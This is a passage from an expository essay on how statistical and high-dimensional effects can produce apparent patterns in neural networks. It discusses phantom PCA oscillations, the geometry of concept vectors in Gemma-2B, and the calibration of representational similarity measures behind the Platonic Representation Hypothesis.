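| Random links, given the degrees | 16.4 | 0.65 |
| Preferential attachment | 11.9 | 0.46 |

The engineered network carries about 95 times as much traffic as the one grown by preferential attachment. Its core consists of fast routers with few connections, and its hubs collect slow connections from local users. In the preferential-attachment network, the hubs are in the middle and become bottlenecks. Repeatedly replacing two links, A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B turns one network into another without changing any node's degree, so the degree distribution stays the same.

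A well-known claim held that the Internet had central hubs and that an attack on them could break it apart. Researchers had inferred the central hubs from power-law degrees. Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019), in *Lessons from "A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology"*, explain why that inference fails. Preferential attachment puts the hubs at the centre, where the whole network depends on them, but a network with the same degrees can have its hubs at the edge, where losing one does only local damage. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* proposes calling a network scale-free only if the products of the degrees of linked nodes also have a high sum, in which case the claim about central hubs holds.

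The 2004 comparison used toy networks and a fictitious router, and it measured capacity rather than resistance to attack. But the real Abilene network fits the engineered design, since its core routers had five to twelve connections each. The example is also enough to refute the inference that any network with these degrees must have central hubs.

An eigenvalue spectrum also omits which input patterns a layer responds to most strongly. The toy layer with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the eigenvalues 9 and 1, and so does a layer with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). But the toy layer responds most strongly when both pixels brighten together, while the other layer responds most strongly when the left pixel brightens alone. Two networks with identical power-law spectra may therefore respond to quite different inputs.

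### Waves and loops from principal components

The analysis can also create a pattern. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most, and researchers often plot a network's activity, or the path of its weights during training, along the first two or three.

Suppose a point takes a random walk through a space with a huge number of dimensions. Random steps in such a space are almost exactly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two positions is therefore proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA depends only on these distances, so almost every such walk gives the same picture. For a long walk of T steps, the position at step t along the kth component is

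$$x_k(t) \propto \frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right),$$

and the variance along that component is proportional to 1/k². Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked this out in *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training*.

In a principal component analysis of a long, high-dimensional random walk, the first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself to form a loop. A researcher who saw these plots could report that the path is nearly two-dimensional, that it oscillates slowly, and that its eigenvalues follow a power law with a slope of −2. These statements would fit the plots, even though the process that generates the walk has no preferred direction and no built-in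 oscillation.

Shinn (2023), in *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis*, found that principal component analysis can produce waves from data that are merely smooth over time or space. If the correlation between two moments depends mainly on the gap between them, the principal components are close to sine waves even if nothing in the data oscillates. Brain recordings and a language model's activations along a sentence could both meet this condition. Before reading meaning into a wave or a loop, researchers can run the same analysis on random data with the same smoothness.

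### A circle from word counts

Similar mathematics can explain a pattern that does reflect the world. In many language models, the representations of the months lie on a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues (2026) trace such shapes to a symmetry in language. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

The effect is easy to see with four seasons. Give each pair of neighbouring seasons a co-occurrence score of 1, each opposite pair a score of 0, and each season a score of 2 with itself. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the scores are

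$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest eigenvalue, 4, belongs to a direction in which all four seasons have the same value, so it does not separate them. The next eigenvalue, 2, occurs twice, with the directions (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Using these as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which are the corners of a square in seasonal order. Twelve months with the same kind of symmetry form a regular twelve-sided figure, which is close to a circle.

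This circle comes from the data, so any method that compresses co-occurrence counts well should find it, with or without a neural network. A researcher could test this explanation by shuffling the names of the months separately in each document, so that every pair of months occurs together about equally often. The twelve points should then be equally far apart, forming a simplex with no calendar order. If the circle still appeared, something other than these counts must be producing it.

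### Universality inherited from data

Data can also give a network a power-law spectrum. If the inputs to a layer have covariance Σ and the layer multiplies them by a matrix W, its outputs have covariance WΣW<sup>T</sup>. When W only rotates the inputs, the two covariance matrices have exactly the same eigenvalues, so any power law in the data also appears in the outputs, even if the layer has learned nothing.

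The same idea may explain neural scaling laws, in which a model's error falls as a power of its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) argues that these laws are mainly a property of the data, provided that the architecture is general enough, although the essay labels the view "pretty uncertain". Suppose the variance of the data along its nth direction is proportional to n<sup>−(1+a)</sup>, and a model of width m learns the m largest directions. The variance it misses is

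$$\sum_{n>m} n^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{m^{-a}}{a}.$$

The error is then a power law in m, with an exponent set by the data.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes more of the pattern to the network. A language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere, and the error from this interference falls as 1/m. Another part of the error falls as one over the number of layers, because the layers average out errors. Both accounts could explain part of the total error, but they predict different effects from changing the data. If researchers changed the spectrum from n<sup>−1.5</sup> to n<sup>−1.8</sup> and kept the architecture fixed, the simple data model predicts that the exponent for width would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, while the error from interference should keep an exponent of 1.

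A defender of universality can accept that a pattern comes from the data and still call it universal. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) describes deep networks as very general learners of whatever structure a dataset contains, and argues that power-law structure is ubiquitous in natural datasets. If so, the pattern will appear in every capable network trained on natural data.

When the pattern comes from the spectrum of the training data, the claim has a different scope. It should extend to learning methods other than neural networks, and it should fail for networks trained on artificial data with a different spectrum. The pattern also reveals less about how networks compute, because a researcher could find it in the raw data.

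### Finding where the explanations disagree

To separate rival explanations, a researcher needs to measure a quantity for which the explanations predict different values. Neural networks are unusually well suited to this. As Simon and colleagues point out, their architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit and measurable, so a researcher can change one and hold the others fixed.

| Possible source | What to change | Result if this is the source |
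|---|---|---|
| Data | Train the same network on data with a different spectrum or symmetry | The pattern follows the data |
| Architecture | Train a different architecture on the same data | The pattern changes |
| Training | Change the batch size or stop training early | The pattern changes |
| Analysis | Analyse random data with the same smoothness and size | The pattern is still there |

Several sources can contribute to the same pattern at once. For example, Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment shows that training affects the spectrum of the weights, but the data may affect it too.

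Aitchison and colleagues ran this kind of test on Zipf's law. When the hidden variable is held fixed, the law should disappear if it comes from mixing groups, but survive within each group if something else produces it. They also calculated the fraction of the variance in log frequency that the hidden variable explains.

For English words, part of speech explains 0.58 of the variance. Most parts of speech, including nouns, do not follow Zipf's law on their own, though verbs may. Mixing parts of speech therefore seems to produce much of the Zipfian pattern. However, a high score is informative only if the grouping is justified independently. Grouping words by frequency would give a score close to 1 and explain nothing. Part of speech meets this condition because grammar defines it, but why nouns are so much rarer than conjunctions still needs explaining. Aitchison and colleagues only speculate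 that it is because words like "and" fit into a sentence about anything.

They then studied antibodies from 14 zebrafish, whose amino-acid sequences also follow Zipf's law. Length was a plausible hidden variable, as it is for the monkey's words, because sequences vary in length and there are far more possible long ones than short ones. But length explained less than half of the variance in 12 of the 14 data sets, and only 7% in one. Zipf's law also held among sequences of a single length, even in the data set where length explained the most variance (72%), so mixing lengths was not the main cause. Another study found that the antibody data are described well by a process of random growth and decay, which produces Zipf's law at each length.

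## Geometric patterns that high-dimensional spaces produce by chance

Some geometric patterns appear in almost any set of vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they need no particular cause. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported two geometric patterns in Gemma-2B, another small open model from Google, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*: the step from a general concept such as "animal" to a narrower one such as "mammal" is orthogonal (perpendicular) to the vector for the general concept, and categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form simplices. Critics then produced the same plots from meaningless data.

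### From words to concept vectors

A language model predicts text one token at a time. In the last step it compares a vector λ(x) for the text so far with a stored vector γ(y) for every token y. These stored vectors make up the unembedding matrix, which in Gemma-2B has about 256,000 rows and 2,048 columns. The probability of token y is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}.$$

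The model's predictions depend only on the dot products between token vectors and text vectors. If you stretch every token vector along one axis and shrink every text vector along it by the same factor, the predictions stay the same, but the angles between token vectors change. We therefore cannot determine from the model's behaviour which angles are the right ones.

Park and colleagues settle this by whitening the token vectors. They subtract the mean μ and rescale the cloud until its variance is 1 in every direction:

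$$g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mu),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix. They call the dot product of whitened vectors a "causal inner product", because it should make concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, orthogonal. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats whitening as a choice of how to measure angles. The choice matters here, since Park and colleagues no longer found the orthogonal steps when they centred the vectors without whitening them.

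They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words, from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For each concept, a variant of linear discriminant analysis finds a direction along which all the concept's words have a large and nearly equal value. The average of those values sets the length of the concept vector. This vector is similar to the mean of the words' whitened vectors, and the mean is easier to work with by hand.

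### What the theorem claims

Suppose the vector for "animal" is (3, 0), "mammal" is (3, 2) and "bird" is (3, −2). The steps from animal to mammal and from animal to bird are (0, 2) and (0, −2), and both are orthogonal to the animal vector. The mammal and bird vectors are far from orthogonal to it. The cosine of the angle between each of them and the animal vector is 0.83, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means orthogonal and −1 means opposite.

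Park and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this arrangement. Adding a good animal vector to λ(x) should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word relative to a bird word. That requires the animal vector to have the same dot product with every animal word, and they prove that the orthogonal steps follow from this.

The paper makes a similar argument for simplices. If three category vectors lay on one line, no step along that line could raise the probability of one category without changing the odds between the other two. A model that can assign any probabilities to the categories therefore needs vectors that form a triangle, or a higher-dimensional simplex if there are more than three categories. Both results assume that suitable concept vectors exist, so experiments have to show that Gemma has them.

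### The same plots from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025 blog track), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on other inputs. They first tried words for emotions, expecting words for joy to have negative values along the sadness direction, but the values clustered around zero. Then they made up five nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These gave the same orthogonal pattern and simplices as the animals, and so did an untrained unembedding matrix filled with random numbers. In the abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

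One part of their explanation is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Take two random vectors of length one in d dimensions, and rotate the axes until the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the typical size of the cosine is

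$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2048}} \approx 0.022.$$

Simplices arise by chance just as easily. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, any set of up to 2,049 random points forms a simplex. If the points' vectors also have similar lengths, the simplex is nearly regular because the cosines between them are small. A plot of four or five category vectors would therefore almost inevitably show a simplex.

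In a high-dimensional space, a new random point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest shape without dents that contains them), even when there are very many of them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. A new point is likely to land inside the hull only if there are more than about 2<sup>d/2</sup>/d others. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, that is about 10<sup>305</sup> points.

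Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in real image data. They ran about a million training images through a trained image classifier and kept 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 dimensions. The share of new images inside the hull of the training images was 90% with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. With random weights in the classifier, the shares were 91%, 30% and 3%, so training made little difference.

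### Whitening six tokens

Whitening can force a simplex exactly. Suppose there are n token vectors, centred so that they add up to zero, in a space of at least n − 1 dimensions. Unless they happen to line up, they span n − 1 dimensions, and whitening gives them the same variance in each. The table of their dot products then has n − 1 equal eigenvalues and one zero, which belongs to the vector (1, 1, …, 1) because the tokens add up to zero. Apart from an overall scale, only one matrix fits that description:

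$$K = I - \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{T}.$$

Each token vector's dot product with itself is 1 − 1/n, and its dot product with any other token vector is −1/n. Every pair therefore has a cosine of −1/(n − 1), so the vectors form a regular simplex. For six tokens the cosine is (−1/6)/(5/6) = −0.2, whether the tokens are six kinds of bird or six words picked at random.

*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result without centring, where the vectors become exactly orthogonal. The paper shows that whitening the training and test data together in this way prevents a network with a fully connected first layer from learning anything that helps it on the test data.

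Made-up hierarchies then pass the orthogonality test as well. Golechha and colleagues label six tokens a to f, call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a, which is one of the bleggs, a "lant". Give each token length one and let the blegg vector be the mean of a, b and c. Its dot product with a is (1 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2. Its dot product with itself is the average of nine products, (3 − 6 × 0.2)/9, which is also 0.2. The step from blegg to lant is therefore exactly orthogonal to blegg. (Golechha and colleagues add the vectors instead of averaging them, and with sums the relation fails.)

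This works only because the lant is one of the bleggs. If two concept vectors of equal length were unrelated, and so nearly orthogonal, the step from the first to the second would have a cosine of about −1/√2, or −0.71, with the first. Near-orthogonality alone therefore cannot explain the pattern that Park and colleagues reported, but it can when combined with nested word lists.

A commenter on the post by Golechha and colleagues raised a related doubt, asking why anyone would expect the nonsense plot to look different. Its horizontal axis comes from all five nonsense categories together and its vertical axis from one of them, so the words in that one category help set both axes and are bound to score high on both. The same doubt applies to the original plot, because the mammal words also helped set the animal direction.

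Another problem with the emotion plot is that it shows individual joy words but no concept vector for joy. When the joy and sadness vectors are estimated from the same word lists, their cosine is about 0.22, ten times the typical value for random vectors. A positive value is plausible because words for opposite emotions appear in similar sentences.

### When tokens outnumber dimensions

Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot put them all at equal distances. It still fixes some averages. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists three exact properties of whitened vectors: their mean is zero, their covariance is the identity, and their mean squared length is d. If the lengths are roughly equal, it follows that the average cosine between tokens is still −1/(n − 1), now practically zero, and that the typical size of a cosine is

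$$\sqrt{\frac{n - d}{d\,(n - 1)}}.$$

When n is d + 1, this equals 1/(n − 1), as in the regular simplex. For Gemma it is 0.022, the same as for random vectors.

But these averages do not determine which tokens are close together. For any one token, the squared cosines with all the tokens add up to n/d, or 125, so a word could have a cosine of 0.3 with more than a thousand related words. Wadia and colleagues likewise expect whitening to have little effect when n is much larger than d. By their count, it would remove only about 0.4% of the independent numbers involved for a vocabulary of Gemma's size. Gemma's embeddings can therefore still contain a lot of real structure after whitening, and "trivially true" is too strong as a general verdict.

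### Shuffled vectors and unseen words

In one of several baselines in the version published in 2025, Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a random concept. The cosines were far from zero, which they took as evidence that high-dimensional geometry does not explain the result. But unrelated vectors should give cosines of about −0.71 in this test, so the baseline does not rule out nested word lists as the explanation.

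Their shuffled baseline is more informative. They kept the token vectors and word lists but randomly reassigned the vectors to words, which destroys any link to meaning. The orthogonal steps remained, and they explain in an appendix that nested word lists alone can produce them.

They then estimated each concept vector from its own random 70% of words, so the child's words were no longer all in the parent's sample. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This is close to the −0.24 expected if token vectors are orthogonal and the parent has twice as many words as the child. The cosines for the real vectors don't shift this way because words in a real category share a common direction, so different samples of them give similar concept vectors.

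Two other results support a common direction. Park and colleagues projected the remaining 30% of words onto each concept vector and divided the result by that vector's length. The average was near 1 for the real vectors, as the theory predicts, and near 0 for the shuffled ones. Sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors in Gemma, while shuffled siblings were nearly orthogonal. Nested lists cannot explain this similarity because siblings share few or no words.

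The orthogonal steps themselves are weaker evidence, even with real categories. If concept vectors are plain means and the children divide up all of a parent's words, the parent vector p is the average of the child vectors c<sub>i</sub>, weighted by their shares s<sub>i</sub> of the words. Then

$$\sum_i s_i\,(c_i - p)\cdot p = p\cdot p - p\cdot p = 0.$$

The steps are orthogonal to the parent on average, whatever the words mean. This holds only roughly for Park and colleagues' data, because they use a different estimator and WordNet's categories are less tidy. Still, an average cosine near zero is the default, so the evidence has to come from how little individual children deviate from it.

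Park and colleagues also tested whether their vectors change the right predictions. Adding a plant-to-animal vector of length one raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by −0.06. However, they estimated the vectors from the same words they tested. With two random categories of 100 words each, this would give a change of about

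$$\sqrt{2048\left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 6.4.$$

The largest effect, 14.4 for a scientist-to-contestant vector, is harder to attribute to chance, because random categories of the minimum size, 50 words, would give only about 9.1. An unrelated direction would give the near-zero change found for mammals and reptiles. Individual pairs varied by 1.22, not far below the 1.41 expected for random pairs of words. The test would be much stronger if it were repeated on unseen words.

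This leaves a narrower claim than the original, that Gemma's token vectors reflect WordNet's categories. Park and colleagues found largely similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. The simplex plots are not evidence for this claim. A better test would check whether unseen words gather more tightly at the corners for real categories than for nonsense ones. The method also covers only the final layer and, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, only concepts that are single tokens, which excludes "Babe Ruth" as a baseball player.

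### Hierarchy from word counts

A prediction about the order of the splits goes further beyond the default. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. They prove that, in an idealised tree, this makes the main directions of variation separate broad branches before finer ones.

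In one example, organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Each additional step between two words in this hierarchy reduces their association to about 29% of its previous value. The eigenvalue for the split between plants and animals is then about 1.5 times that for the split between birds and fish. Random vectors would have nearly equal eigenvalues and no such order.

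Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many 15-word trees from WordNet. Gemma-2B's token vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors, with or without whitening, so this result does not depend on the disputed choice of angles.

They also repeated the orthogonality test of Park and colleagues on vectors built only from their model of word co-occurrence, and the steps were again close to orthogonal. The hierarchy in Gemma is therefore real, but it need not come from a mechanism that keeps general and specific concepts separate. Their theory covers simple word embeddings but does not yet explain how training a full language model leads to the same geometry.

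Shuffling the whole vocabulary also doesn't rule out that words in a category have similar vectors because they are similar in frequency or length. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a stricter control for WordNet categories in Pythia-160M, another small language model. It compares each category with sets of random tokens matched on frequency, length, capitalisation, the size of their vectors and other properties. If a category is easier to recognise than these matched sets, its tokens share something beyond those properties. The analysis uses only 20 random sets per category, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which requires a category to beat all 20.

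## Measuring whether two networks represent things alike

A researcher can look for the patterns described so far in a single network, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is about how networks compare with one another. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even in different modalities are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Images and captions correspond to the shadows, and networks trained on them supposedly recover the objects.

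### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They gave each model the same 1,000 photographs of places. For each photograph, they found the ten others with the nearest representations, then counted how many of those ten each pair of models had in common. Models that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks shared more neighbours with each other. But 60 of the 78 are convolutional networks trained with contrastive learning (learning to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones), many of them on artificial images. The strong models probably had more similar training data than the weak ones, so the result does not show whether competence or similar data made their representations alike.

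The second comparison, between vision models and language models, used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then checked whether the nearest neighbours of each image matched those of its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers leave open whether the gap between that and 1 is noise or a major difference.

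They suggest three reasons for convergence:

- Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
- If there is a best representation, larger models can get closer to it.
- Training favours simple solutions, and may do so more strongly in larger models.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence is exact. A contrastive learner there sees which events tend to occur close together in time. Its best solution makes the dot product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to

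$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

the logarithm of how much more often events a and b occur together than they would by chance. If thunder and lightning occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, this is about 3.9. If every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, images and sentences have the same co-occurrence statistics, and both kinds of model arrive at the same similarities. As with the circle of months, the shared structure would then come from the data.

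Real images and sentences do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the explanation that they converge to a probability distribution over events. It argues that such a distribution is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

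### Two scores that can disagree

The score in both comparisons is the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN. If N<sub>A</sub>(i) and N<sub>B</sub>(i) are the k nearest neighbours of input i in networks A and B, then for n inputs

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

The main alternative is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which uses all pairs of inputs. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' representations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and with the mean of every column subtracted. Linear CKA is

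$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^T Y\|_F^2}{\|X^T X\|_F\,\|Y^T Y\|_F},$$

where ‖M‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. CKA is 1 if the dot products between inputs are the same in both networks, apart from an overall scale.

Suppose two networks have one unit each and represent six pictures as follows.

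| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 10 |
| Dog | 1 | 11 |
| Car | 10 | 0 |
| Bus | 11 | 1 |
| Apple | 20 | 20 |
| Pear | 21 | 21 |

In both networks, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the car's is the bus and the apple's is the pear, so mKNN at k = 1 is 1. But the overall arrangement differs because the groups are in a different order, so CKA, which for single units is the squared correlation, is only 0.25.

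Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They then switched to mKNN, reasoning that it may not matter whether two networks agree on exactly how different two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This is reasonable, but their main result depends on a measure they chose after seeing the weak result from CKA.

The choice of measure also affects what the hypothesis means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters say which transformations leave a representation the same. If any linear map is allowed, agreement on a small sample is almost trivial. For example, a linear map can usually send the 4,096-dimensional vectors for 1,024 captions exactly onto any other 1,024 vectors, including random ones. Models of different widths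 will generally fail if all distances must match exactly.

### Wide networks look alike by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two factors that raise similarity scores without any real similarity. One is the network's width, the number of units in a layer.

Take two unrelated networks with d<sub>x</sub> and d<sub>y</sub> units, each with a variance of 1 and independent of the others. The true covariance between any unit of one and any unit of the other is zero. But a covariance estimated from n inputs is never exactly zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d<sub>x</sub>d<sub>y</sub> such covariances, so the sum of their squares averages

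$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n - 1}.$$

To turn this into a CKA score, let both networks have d units and Gaussian activity. The numerator is then about d²/n, after dividing everything by the same power of n. Each factor in the denominator is the square root of about d + d²/n, where d comes from the units' own variances and d²/n from chance covariances between units of the same network. The ratio is

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d}{n + d}.$$

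The chance baseline for mKNN is k/(n − 1), regardless of network width, because a random set of k neighbours out of n − 1 contains each of the other network's k neighbours with that probability.

| Units per network | CKA by chance, 1,024 inputs | mKNN by chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Lowering the CKA baseline to 0.01 at 4,096 units would take about 400,000 inputs. Real networks have lower baselines than those in the table because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

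As with the accidental simplices in Gemma, random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so every network has almost the same table of dot products. Shuffling the inputs barely changes this table. The effect also inflates the measured similarity of networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two networks share part of their signal and have a true CKA of, say, 0.25, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed.

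### The best of many layers

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Nobody knows beforehand which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with two layers each have four pairs, while networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of four would average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 768 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller.

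Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with artificial networks made of random numbers. The highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with two, even though the networks had no real similarity. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the effects of width and depth can both look like convergence with scale.

Searching hundreds of layer pairs for the best match should inflate mKNN scores only slightly. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, chance scores should vary by only about 0.001 if the inputs are roughly independent. The search would then raise the chance baseline from about 0.010 to 0.013, far below the best observed score of 0.16.

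### Calibration by shuffling

The remedy is a permutation test on the number that the researcher actually reports. For a vision model and a language model, with 500 shuffles, it works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Use the same new order in every layer of the language model.
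3. Recompute all the layer pairs and record the highest score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 shuffled maxima.
5. Sort these together with the real maximum. The 476th of the 501 values, counting from the lowest, is the threshold τ for a 5% significance level.
6. Rescale the real maximum T:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. A CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while an mKNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 becomes 0.15. The lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, which occurs when the real maximum is higher than all the shuffled ones.

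Each shuffle must be applied to every layer because layers in the same network resemble each other. If a random pairing happens to suit layer 10, it will probably suit layer 11 too, so 32 layers give far fewer than 32 independent chances of a high score. Shuffling each layer separately would make those chances independent, which would push the threshold too high and hide real similarity. If all 32 layers were identical, for example, the real comparison would have one chance of a high score, while the simulated one would have 32. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum overstates similarity instead. When Gröger and colleagues tried this on unrelated networks, the scores still rose with depth.

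### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of models, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. They used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, the same kind of data as the original study. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

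| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for width bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA weakened a lot, while the trend in mKNN hardly changed. Videos and their captions gave a similar result when the video models were large enough. The raw correlation of 0.86 for CKA is consistent with the very weak trend in the original study, because scores can rise steadily with capability but only by a small amount.

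A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but it is hard to interpret because the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models, which come from three families released in 2022 and 2023. There are therefore far fewer than 204 independent observations. All 204 pairs remained significantly similar on both kinds of measure, most of them at the lowest possible p-value, so the vision and language models do share some global structure. However, calibration removed most of the evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

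On this basis, Gröger and colleagues propose that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because two networks with the same geometry would have the same neighbours, but, as the six pictures show, networks can share neighbours without sharing geometry. They say that because similarity has no natural scale, they can report whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence but cannot prove convergence.

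### Calibration can remove a real trend

The corrected version of CKA in the table already removes the width bias, but its correlation with capability was still 0.65 before calibration by shuffling reduced it to zero. Either the remaining trend came from searching many layers, or the calibration removed a real effect.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum can understate how alike two networks are, because the highest real score and the highest shuffled score may come from different layers. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.20, and another has a CKA of 0.55 and a chance level of 0.50. The first pair is clearly more alike than chance, and would score 0.50 if calibrated alone. But the threshold for the maximum comes from the second pair, so the reported score is (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.20. If larger models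 have more layers with a high chance level, their calibrated scores will fall for this reason alone.

On the original LLaMA models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, and prepared the features as in the original study, the trend in calibrated CKA with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that the question of global convergence remains open. The p-values are still valid because they only concern whether a similarity exists, but comparing calibrated maxima across models of different sizes is less reliable than it seemed.

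### A shuffle only rules out no relationship

The shuffled data represent two unrelated networks, so almost any relationship is enough to beat that baseline. Suppose two networks sort the 1,024 pictures into the same 16 categories of 64, then choose each picture's ten neighbours at random from its category. Each picture has 63 possible neighbours, so the two sets of ten overlap by 10/63 on average. That is about 0.16, the best score that Huh and colleagues reported, and sharing the 16 categories would be enough to produce it.

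A stricter null model would shuffle captions only within each category. If the real score were still higher than the shuffled scores, the networks would have to share structure finer than the categories.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested for finer agreement by using larger collections of data. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only a few other cars as possible neighbours, so both networks place it near them. In a large one, its nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose in the vision model, but captions about the same make in the language model. For one vision model and one language model, mKNN at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew. The trend with language-model strength also weakened with a million pairs, and it levelled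 off when they added more recent models to the original test. They conclude that images and text share coarse categories but do not converge on one representation.

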